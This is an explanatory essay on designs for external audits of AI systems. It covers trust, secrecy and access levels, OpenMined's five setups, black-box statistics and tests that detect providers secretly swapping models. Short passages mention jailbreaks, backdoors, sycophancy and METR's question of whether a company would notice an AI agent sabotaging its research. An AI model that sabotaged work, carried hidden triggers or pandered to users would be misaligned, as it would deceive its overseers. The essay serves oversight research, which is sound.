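# Audit designs for AI systems: how trust, budget and the question asked determine the setup

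## The parties to an AI audit, what each protects, and the basic tools

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by someone outside the company or public body that holds it. The auditor asks questions about the system and reports the answers to people who cannot check for themselves. The auditor usually needs something that the system's owner keeps secret, and often has secrets too.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company's model gives dangerous answers about biology. The company will not share the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the company's safeguards. The researcher will not share the test questions, because the company could train the model to refuse exactly those questions, and a good result would then be little evidence of how the model answers others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)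 describes two such test sets: the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses.

Until recently, one side had to reveal what it wanted to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the choice from the perspective of Google DeepMind, a model owner. Either the evaluators handed over their prompts or the company handed over its weights. When an auditor works through an interface on the owner's servers, the auditor exposes its prompts. The owner can promise not to log them, and contracts can back the promise, but the auditor cannot check whether the owner keeps it.

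### What each party protects

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the conflict in terms of sets. Let $P_M$ be the information the model owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, let $P_E$ be the information the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is non-empty, and a *mutual* privacy problem exists if both are. "Information" here includes access to things such as models and datasets.

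In the biology case, both overlaps contain something, because the researcher needs to run the owner's model and the owner needs the researcher's questions. The owner needs the questions only because the model runs on its own machines. If the model could be run on the questions in a machine that neither side can read, the researcher would need only the answers, and the owner would need only some assurance about what the machine does. The size of the overlap therefore depends partly on the audit design, meaning the arrangement of access, rules and technology used for the audit.

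The owner has many things to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues put the weights first, since training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars when they wrote. They add the architecture, training methods, datasets, the procedure for generating answers and the details of the safeguards. Some motives for secrecy are less presentable, as when an owner keeps training data closed to avoid copyright claims. Small disclosures can also matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an auditor who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of its size and architecture. An auditor with several companies as clients may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

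The auditor protects the test questions, and often the scoring method as well, because an owner who knows the metric can build the system to score well on it. Some questions are sensitive in themselves, such as those government experts write about weapons or cyberattacks. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, suggest that keeping prompts secret could also make it easier for auditors to run private businesses, since the prompts would then be intellectual property.

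An audit involves third parties when it examines what happens to people after they use a system. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without seeing it, makes this case in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. For example, a film service knows which film it recommended before bed but not whether the viewer slept. A hospital or bank may hold the missing records, and it has to protect its patients or customers from both the system's owner and the auditor.

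The public, insurers, investors and lawmakers also rely on the audit's result. The owner's logs may contain their conversations, so a leak could harm them too. They need the audit to examine the product they actually use, and they have to trust an auditor whom the owner may be paying.

### Leaks, fakes and omissions

Confidentiality is the assurance that neither party's secrets leak to the other during the audit. Owners ask for it first, but the researcher with the biology questions wants it just as much.

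Authenticity is the assurance that nobody has faked, swapped or altered the model or data under audit. It mainly matters to the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version of a model that sells best may not be the version that does best in an audit, so an owner has a reason to show one to the auditor and another to customers. They propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. If the owner assigns the identifier, though, the auditor has to trust the owner to do so honestly, unless something ties the identifier to the actual file.

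Stronger confidentiality can make authenticity harder to establish. OpenMined proposes five setups, ordered by budget, trust and type of question. In the simplest, the auditor never sees the data and has to believe that it is genuine. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) compares confidentiality to a letter's envelope and authenticity to its signature and wax seal. The envelope keeps strangers from reading the letter but doesn't show whether it is forged, while the signature and seal show who wrote it and that nobody has tampered with it.

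Completeness is the assurance that nothing relevant was left out of the audit. If the owner deletes the worst week from a usage log, the log can mislead even if every remaining line is authentic. Models can also be left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers keep many models, including checkpoints saved during training, internal research models and versions for particular customers. An audit can be right about the main product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

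Completeness is harder to test than authenticity because the auditor has to rule out objects that nobody has mentioned, not just check whether a given object is the right one. Compute accounting is a partial remedy. Large training runs occupy many chips for a long time, so an auditor who knows how many chips a company has, and what each was doing, can look for chip time not accounted for by the declared projects. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging and expect auditors in less demanding audits to take compute figures on trust. A modest retraining of an existing model would also leave a much smaller gap in the accounts than training a new one.

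### What an auditor can examine, and how deeply

| Object | Example question |
| --- | --- |
| Usage logs (records of real use) | Does a video site's algorithm favour suggestive videos? |
| Training data | Does the dataset contain a particular copyrighted book? |
| The model | Can it help someone rescue a failed experiment with a poxvirus? |
| The deployed system (the model plus its filters, instructions and tools) | Does the product refuse a request that the bare model would answer? |
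| The organisation | Did managers follow the company's own release rules before launch? |

OpenMined regards user logs as the gold standard because they record what happened to real people, whereas test prompts rely on guesses about what users might do. This seems right for harm that has already occurred. Logs do not help much with the biology question, because an unreleased model has no public usage to log and the worry is about a rare user who may not have turned up yet. The auditor instead has to test the model, preferably in a version without safeguards, to learn the most it can do. Testing the deployed system shows whether the safeguards hold. Brundage and colleagues go further and treat the whole company as the most important unit of analysis, since components that work well individually can still combine into an unsafe system.

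The auditor can have more or less access to each object. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. Gray-box access adds some internals and records, such as the model's probabilities for each word or samples of internal logs. With white-box access, the auditor sees everything, including the weights.

Papers disagree about what gray-box access includes. Charnock and colleagues allow that black-box access may include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Brundage and colleagues count the chain of thought as gray-box in their glossary, but list it under black-box access when describing their least demanding audits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use without any view of the model's internals, which is close to the reverse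 of the usual meaning. Readers therefore learn little from an owner's statement that it granted gray-box access unless the owner also lists what it provided.

Deeper access lets an auditor measure a model more precisely and investigate new kinds of question. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often a model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question about pathogens. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the question a hundred times and, if the true rate is 50%, estimate it with a standard error of five percentage points. An auditor who can see the model's next-word probabilities can read the rate directly. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also search for abilities that the model has but does not show in ordinary replies.

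*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) emphasize the limits of that access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The two positions are compatible, and the practical dispute is over how to give auditors deeper access without handing over the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) list an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights.

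Besides access to the model, an auditor also needs time and information about the model, such as its training data and the company's own test results. Charnock and colleagues treat access, information and time as separate matters. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Four technical tools

Four tools recur in the more ambitious audit designs. Each can protect secrets or expose tampering, but each works only on what the owner puts in, so none can ensure by itself that the owner has included everything relevant.

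A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a model or dataset without revealing it. It works like a football prediction sealed in an envelope and left with a neighbour before the match, so that the neighbour can't read it and the person who wrote it can't change it. A company can publish a commitment to its model on the day of the audit. If it later changes even one weight, the model will no longer match the commitment. Someone still has to check the commitment against the model that customers are using.

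A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Smartphones use one for face recognition (*SpliTEE*, 2026). In an audit, the model and the test questions can both enter the enclave encrypted, and only the agreed result comes out. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software the enclave is running, so each side can check the program before sending in anything secret. The parties then need to trust each other less but the chip maker more. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first pilot of this arrangement in which both sides had real secrets, using a proprietary Google model and an unpublished set of test prompts.

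A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, someone can convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. The owner of the balls then says whether they were swapped. A guess is right half the time, so twenty correct guesses in a row would happen about once in a million attempts ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). The friend is convinced but still does not know which ball is red. Similarly, the owner of a model could prove that the model reached a certain score without revealing its weights, although such proofs take a great deal of computation for large models.

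Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to answers so that they reveal very little about any one person. A survey on an embarrassing subject can do this with coins. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Any single "yes" may be the result of a coin toss, but the noise averages out across the group. If a share $p$ of people would truthfully answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{4}$, so 40% yes answers point to a true share of 30%. The standard error of that estimate is about one percentage point with ten thousand respondents and about ten with a hundred. An auditor can therefore learn a lot this way from the logs of a large service, but little about a small group of its users.

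## OpenMined's five setups, ordered by budget, trust and type of question

In June 2023 Andrew Trask and colleagues at OpenMined proposed a way for owners to choose an audit design. The owner should first work out its budget for outside access, how much it and the auditor trust each other, and what types of question the auditor wants to ask, and then pick one of five setups. The cheapest is a server that answers questions about a log, and the most elaborate would make it very hard for the owner to cheat. OpenMined started from the faults in owners' existing arrangements.

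### Open release, on-site access and fixed interfaces

| Arrangement | Main cost | Questions it allows | Who carries the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release, or a copy for the auditor | The auditor's computing power and engineering time | Almost any question about the released files | The owner, who cannot control the copy, and the public if the model is dangerous |
| On-site access | Vetting, travel, secure premises, staff to review the work | Most questions that the host's rules and equipment permit | The owner, whose visitor may see more than the audit needs |
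| Fixed interface built by the company | Engineers to build it and to add each new function | Only those the interface supports | The auditor, whose questions the owner can read |

OpenMined considers open release unworkable for most commercial systems. A confidentiality agreement doesn't help much, because an owner can hardly control what people do with information once they have it. *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases*, a paper from OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that open release can spread harmful capabilities.

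Giving one auditor a private copy avoids some of this. However, *OpenMined*, a profile of the nonprofit on the UK government's website, warns that the copy can come to differ from the version in production. The auditor could then inspect the whole model and still report on a version that no customer uses.

OpenMined's example of on-site access is the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where outside researchers analyse sensitive records. A researcher with "special sworn status" enters the building without electronic devices, writes code at a secure computer, submits it to an analyst employed by the centre and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, the analyst runs the code and sends the output. Researchers can ask many kinds of question this way because they write the analysis themselves, but the centre has to vet every visitor, and researchers have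 to wait for an employee to run their code. A company that hosts auditors on its premises also controls who comes, when they work and how much computing power they get.

With a fixed interface, researchers don't have to travel. The company builds a web service that answers particular requests, and many researchers can use it at little extra cost. This works well if they all ask similar questions, but otherwise the company has to keep paying engineers to add functions. The company can also use the cost of a new function as a plausible excuse for refusing an awkward question.

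In OpenMined's view, on-site access and fixed interfaces both rely on a trusted insider to fetch what an outsider asks for. OpenMined's software, PySyft, keeps this arrangement but lets the auditor write the request as a program, test it on fake data with the same structure as the real data, and ask the owner to run it. Trask's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) compares this to using a sniffer dog at the entrance to a venue instead of emptying every bag. The owner only has to decide whether to answer the question, without having to trust a researcher with its data.

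This probably makes the owner's decision sound easier than it is, because someone at the company has to read each program closely enough to notice whether a harmless-looking calculation would reveal too much.

### Questions that need several organisations' data

Many questions about harm depend on records that the system's owner does not have. OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities* notes, for example, that the sleep data that the film service lacks may be in a sleep-tracking app.

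Trask raised a harder question with the Senate: does a particular AI system correlate with mental health problems among Americans? The platform has records of what its algorithm did, and medical institutions such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have health data. Neither side can share its data with the other or safely publish it. A researcher cannot get the health data by visiting the platform's headquarters or using its interface, because the platform does not have it. Researchers have therefore had to work with coarser evidence, such as a correlation between universities' adoption of a platform and mental health problems among their students.

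The traditional solution is a trusted intermediary, an organisation that all the data holders trust to keep their data and supervise its use. OpenMined thinks such organisations exist but are very hard to find. Suppose an auditor needs data from a hospital and a bank. The intermediary has to understand both industries well enough to know which uses of the data are safe. An organisation with that expertise probably works in one of them, and so may have a conflict of interest.

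The problem gets worse as more organisations join. A study of how a credit-scoring algorithm affects people's welfare might need medical, financial and educational records, and OpenMined doubts that anyone is both expert in all these fields and neutral between them. The data holders may also worry that the intermediary favours one of them over another, and with ten organisations there are 45 pairs in which that suspicion could arise.

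OpenMined would replace the intermediary with a secure enclave that uses the data only in ways that every contributor has approved. Contributors who do not trust the enclave's hardware could use secure multi-party computation, in which their own computers compute a result together without revealing anyone's inputs to the others. Either way, the hospital and the bank would each have their own staff judge uses of their data, so nobody would need to be an expert in both.

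However, giving every data holder a veto can block most requests. If ten data holders each approve nine requests in ten, and decide independently, all ten will approve only about 35% of requests ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). OpenMined also leaves open how a hospital should judge a request when it cannot see what the bank has contributed.

Some evidence suggests that these human problems are the harder ones. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had led one of OpenMined's platforms, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, NGOs, policy advisers and academics. It found that the main friction was organisational. Even when the enclave worked as intended, collaborators struggled with governance overhead, unclear enforcement of their policies and the meaning of low-level security guarantees. The designer's prototypes included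 a page where data holders could discuss a proposed computation and vote on it. So an enclave may be able to hold the data in place of an intermediary, but the contributors still have to negotiate with each other.

### The five setups

Setup 1 is the simplest, cheapest and least flexible. The owner loads a fixed dataset, such as a user log or training data, onto a server, and the auditor sends programs to run on it. In OpenMined's example, the dataset is a 100-row log from GPT-2, an early language model, and the auditor measures how toxic the model's replies were.

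The researcher with secret biology questions could do little with Setup 1, because a log contains only answers a model has already given and the owner reads all the code the auditor submits.

OpenMined says none of the five setups requires the owner to trust the auditor, because the auditor learns only what the owner has approved. Setup 1 requires the auditor to trust the owner, who could edit the log beforehand without interfering with the auditor's program. OpenMined defines the trust factor as mutual trust, but in practice only the auditor's trust in the owner affects the choice of setup.

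Setups 1 to 3 widen the range of questions, and Setups 3 to 5 add layers of verification. A properly built Setup 5 would make it very difficult for the owner to fake, swap or tamper with the assets under audit, so it offers strong authenticity, but it does not offer completeness.

OpenMined published only Setup 1 in detail. It left the others to later posts, but *AI Auditing*, its list of eleven articles on the subject, includes only part 1 of the series. *for AI Auditors*, the page that now introduces OpenMined's software to auditors, does not mention the setups. The five setups are therefore more useful for thinking about which audit design to choose than as a specification an owner could build from.

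OpenMined continued to build audit tools but did not number them as setups. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. It showed how outside evaluators can query a non-public training dataset without access to the model or to sensitive data, which fits the description of Setup 1.

By February 2025 OpenMined had also tried a more sophisticated setup, an enclave tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Beers and Toner compare it with OpenMined's simplest setup, which the video platform Dailymotion had used. The main differences were that the enclave let the evaluator send its own inputs to a model and keep its dataset hidden from the model's owner.

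The owner could still read the evaluator's code, but Beers and Toner report that OpenMined was developing a way to keep that private too. Some of the verification seems to have been further off, since they write only that future setups "could" stop owners from deleting a model's logs or swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. At a roundtable alongside that month's AI Action Summit in Paris, OpenMined's Dave Buckley said one obstacle to independent oversight is that evaluators may be unable to verify that the system in production is the one they evaluated.

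According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, PySyft has since handled confidential code as well as confidential assets from each party, in the 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind.

Hiding code weakens the owner's original safeguard of reading the auditor's program before running it. *Double Blind Evals* describes a replacement in which either party can black out part of its code, but the enclave lets that part call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The owner must trust the list and the software that enforces it, but still doesn't have to trust the auditor.

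### Wider questions and stronger verification are separate purchases

An owner need not pay for a wider range of questions before paying for verification, although the numbering suggests that order. OpenMined argues for outside auditors because they can validate what a company's staff have claimed and cover questions that the staff missed. Validation depends mostly on strong evidence that the data are real, while coverage depends on being able to ask many different questions.

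Suppose a video site claims that suggestive videos made up 2% of its recommendations last year. An auditor can check this with a single count on a fixed log, which is a Setup 1 question, but would want much better verification than Setup 1 provides. The site could publish a commitment to each day's log at midnight, so that anyone could later detect a changed line. Commitments take little compute, and the auditor would gain confidence in the log without being able to ask new kinds of questions. The commitments would not reveal whether the site had altered the log before midnight.

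An auditor with a full copy of a model can ask almost anything about that copy, but may not know whether customers use the same version.

The enclave in the Anthropic trial let the evaluator ask new questions and also produced certificates that it had run only the approved code. An owner who pays for an enclave to allow a wider range of questions therefore gets some verification as well. However, the certificates cover only the software, and the owner still chooses which weights to load. An auditor who suspects that these differ from the real product's weights needs further evidence.

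A setup with strong technical protection can also be limited to a narrow question. In the double-blind design that *Double Blind Evals* describes, the evaluator runs a benchmark and receives aggregate scores. This works well for measuring a model's performance on that benchmark, but not for exploring what else might be wrong with it.

Budget and capability are also only loosely linked. PySyft is free, so an owner using Setup 1 mostly pays for staff time to prepare the fake data and review programs, and that cost grows with the number of different questions. An enclave adds the cost of renting special hardware, although *Double Blind Evals* puts the extra computation at less than 5%.

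The *OpenMined* profile warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without the nonprofit's help, so money alone was not enough to run one at the time. By OpenMined's account, reaching the double-blind pilot took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors.

It also matters whose budget it is. OpenMined's 2023 scheme refers to the owner's budget, but the auditor needs protection from a dishonest owner. An honest owner may gladly pay for verification because it makes a good result more convincing. An owner with something to hide has a strong incentive to say it can afford only Setup 1. In the double-blind design, either party can launch the enclave and pay for it, which gives that party no special power except the ability to switch it off. An auditor with its own funding could therefore buy some verification that the owner would not have chosen.

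Greater spending by either party does not guarantee researchers permission to ask a question, however. Beers and Toner note that in every deployment up to early 2025, the owner could refuse any question. A company could run a flawless Setup 5 and approve only the questions on which it expected to do well. They look to legislation for a remedy. For example, the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would require social media companies to provide internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation has vetted. With a law like that, researchers using Setup 1 might be able to ask harder questions than researchers who have Setup 5 but depend on the owner's goodwill, though with less assurance that the answers were based on genuine data.

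## Testing a model through its public interface

An auditor who opens an ordinary customer account doesn't need the model's owner to approve any questions. The owner may not know about the audit, and the auditor pays the same price per request as other customers. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. They regard AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the highest level that current practice reaches.

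This design would not suit the researcher with secret biology questions, because the owner can read every prompt and the answers come from the product with its safeguards on. It is better suited to questions about how the finished product behaves toward customers.

### What a thousand clean answers establish

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 prompts independently from some population of prompts, and the model answers all of them without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when

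$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

If a model answers 1,000 prompts without a failure, the auditor can put its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For $n$ clean answers the bound is roughly $3/n$, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million prompts takes about three million clean answers. A 1,000-prompt test would miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts about 90% of the time. Even a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million prompts a day.

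The bound covers only prompts of the kind the auditor sampled. A thousand homework questions in English give no bound for questions in Welsh, or for a user who keeps trying to get round the model's refusals. The prompts also have to be independent. If the auditor writes 50 questions and rewords each one 20 times, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, the test has only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6%.

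*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, so the auditor must state where the prompts come from and what to presume before seeing any evidence. If the auditor presumes that the model complies with a rule, a clean run only fails to overturn that presumption, and the owner has no reason to supply more evidence. If the auditor presumes that the model doesn't comply, the owner has to supply enough evidence to show that it does. For a rule that allowed failures in 0.3% of cases, 1,000 clean answers would be enough. The paper criticises New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, for demanding statistical significance without specifying the presumption.

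Auditors who run many tests also have to allow for false alarms. A compliant model has a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty independent tests if each has a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Finding out which model answered

The bound also applies only to the model that answered the queries, and the auditor knows only the name under which the provider sells it. Testing through an ordinary account helps a little, because the auditor gets what other customers get, although a provider may treat test queries differently.

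The company selling access to a model is often not its developer. Many firms rent out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. These firms can save money by instead running a smaller model or a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An auditor can check for this by obtaining a genuine copy of the open-weight model and comparing it with the one the firm provides.

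Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the interface and from the genuine copy, then estimates the distance between the two sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the genuine copy, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the interface, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If the same model produced both sets of replies, two replies from different sets match at as many positions, on average, as two from the same set, so the distance is zero on average.

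In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. The test was weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but its power was 75% when the swap was between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

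Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each one model at one provider) from nine providers in summer 2024, for less than $1 an audit. Eleven differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 1%, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven differences. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test doesn't identify the cause. A bug in the provider's sampling code could produce the same result as a cheaper model.

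Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several tests on harder cases in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and got much worse results. They trained classifiers to recognise a model's style, which had earlier distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. The classifiers did no better than chance at telling 8-bit versions of four models from the originals. Benchmarks barely helped. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their own size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

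The test from Gao and colleagues also did worse in their experiments. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit versions less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when the provider used the 8-bit version for only a fifth of the replies, the test flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one. Log-probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was, gave stronger evidence, but many providers don't publish them and they vary slightly with hardware and software.

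Partial substitution is the case a cost-cutting provider would probably find most attractive, and Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for it. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and gives each reply a score:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The surprisal $s_t$ is the negative log of the probability that the claimed model assigns to token $t$ of the reply. If the claimed model had written the token, $s_t$ would have mean $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. A high score therefore means that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write the reply.

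Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. These differences tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model that answers one request in ten leaves a few odd replies among many normal ones. The test removes the common shift by choosing the temperature that brings the total score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. Mei and colleagues set the threshold for this count by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which gave thresholds between five and eight replies out of 200.

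With 200 requests, the test cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. The table shows how often the test detected another model answering 10% of the requests sold as Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Long replies, provider's default settings |
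| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

On the short replies, an adapted version of the 2024 test never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release. API-TAIL does much better overall, but it did badly on the case in the last row, and only slightly better there when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. It also passed 4-bit versions on short replies, partly by design, because the honest configurations include some low-precision weights. An endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to each prompt failed 79% of short-reply audits and 99% of long-reply ones, so failing an audit doesn't prove that the model was swapped.

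API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5. For those, an auditor can compare a reseller's responses with responses from the developer's official interface. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) makes this comparison one prompt at a time and combines the evidence, so a strong difference on a few prompts can still count.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which compares replies to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 failed. In trials where they knew the true model, the tool missed 5% of swaps and wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the right model, while the 2024 equality test missed about 19% of swaps.

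In four of the eleven failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution that a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make. A pass can also be misleading. The tool correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was 84% through Google's interface and about 37% through theirs. Safety results from those services would not have described the product Google's customers get.

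If the developer is under suspicion, the auditor has no independent reference against which to check a closed model's replies. Comparing this month's replies with last month's can reveal a change, but not whether the model was the one named to begin with. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that behavioural tests cannot verify that a provider is serving the expected version of a model. Attestation by a secure enclave gives stronger evidence that the model has not been swapped, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

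### The case against relying on prompts and replies

Even when the right model answers, Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. Testers can prove that a failure exists by finding one bad reply, but they cannot rule out failures from any finite number of good replies without further assumptions. The 0.3% bound assumes that prompts are sampled at random from a stated population, which is not how people trying to misuse a model choose them.

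Auditors can't try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues note that typical test sets miss jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures much more efficiently by computing how small changes to a prompt would affect the output. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether dangerous knowledge resurfaces, since a small number of new examples can undo a developer's safety training.

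Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. An auditor with access to the model's internal state can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics in any conversation. This would be stronger evidence than transcripts, though the classifier may also fail because it is too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

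They add that a black-box auditor cannot test the model separately from its filters, and learns little about how to fix a fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match its actual reasoning. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope, although they too say that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, needs only black-box access.

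The reply in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is mostly practical. Black-box tests reveal few of the owner's secrets, and an auditor can reuse them on a model with a different architecture if the input and output types are the same. They are also easy to repeat. To test a human hiring department, an auditor would have to assemble everyone involved to judge sample applications, and the staff could hide their real preferences. The paper overstates its case when it calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, as the experiments with swapped models show. Its argument about Local Law 144 is better, because the law concerns the rates at which a tool selects different groups, and an auditor with suitable applications can estimate those rates from outputs alone.

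Independence may be the strongest point in favour of black-box audits. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit outsiders' access unless the law requires them to grant it, so a deep audit usually happens on the developer's terms. Anyone who doubts a black-box result can buy an account and repeat the test for a few dollars. Several cheap audits by rival groups may well be worth more than one deep audit by a group the developer chose if the goal is to measure how often a product misbehaves in ordinary use. But a clean black-box result is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone make a weapon, however many groups obtain it.

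### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

A customer account still comes with terms of service, and the developer can close it. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), developers often claimed in their documents to support independent research but didn't state when testing would break the rules. Many researchers hesitated to test OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. Some companies had begun to use their terms to deter analysis, particularly of copyright claims. Such analysis can reveal problems like the "visual plagiarism problem" that an artist found in the image generator Midjourney.

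The paper proposes a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Existing safe harbours covered security research but not other good-faith work, so a researcher who found a way to steal users' data might have had protection that one measuring racial bias lacked.

In January 2026 a general safe harbour was still only a recommendation. Brundage and colleagues urged policymakers and developers to introduce targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They wanted to protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and to avoid leaving a gap in liability.

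A developer's promise to protect researchers' accounts would do little in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. Zhang and colleagues found that most researchers whose papers used unofficial resellers worked in places such as China, where access to some closed models is restricted. These researchers have no account with the developer, and they often cannot tell which model they are testing.

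## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: access under contract

An owner can show confidential material to a few chosen experts who have signed an agreement, instead of leaving outsiders to test its products through customer accounts. The experts publish their conclusions, and everyone else relies on their judgement. This design needs no special hardware or cryptography. It also suits questions that testers can't answer through any interface, such as whether a company would notice if one of its own AI agents sabotaged its research.

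That question matters in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. All three work at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. In its risk reports, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe and defends the estimate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report under review on 14 August 2026, and it covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" in February to "low".

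### What METR received, and on what terms

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic withheld from the public version. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the public report.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. Anthropic's comments led to small wording changes and some improvements in method.

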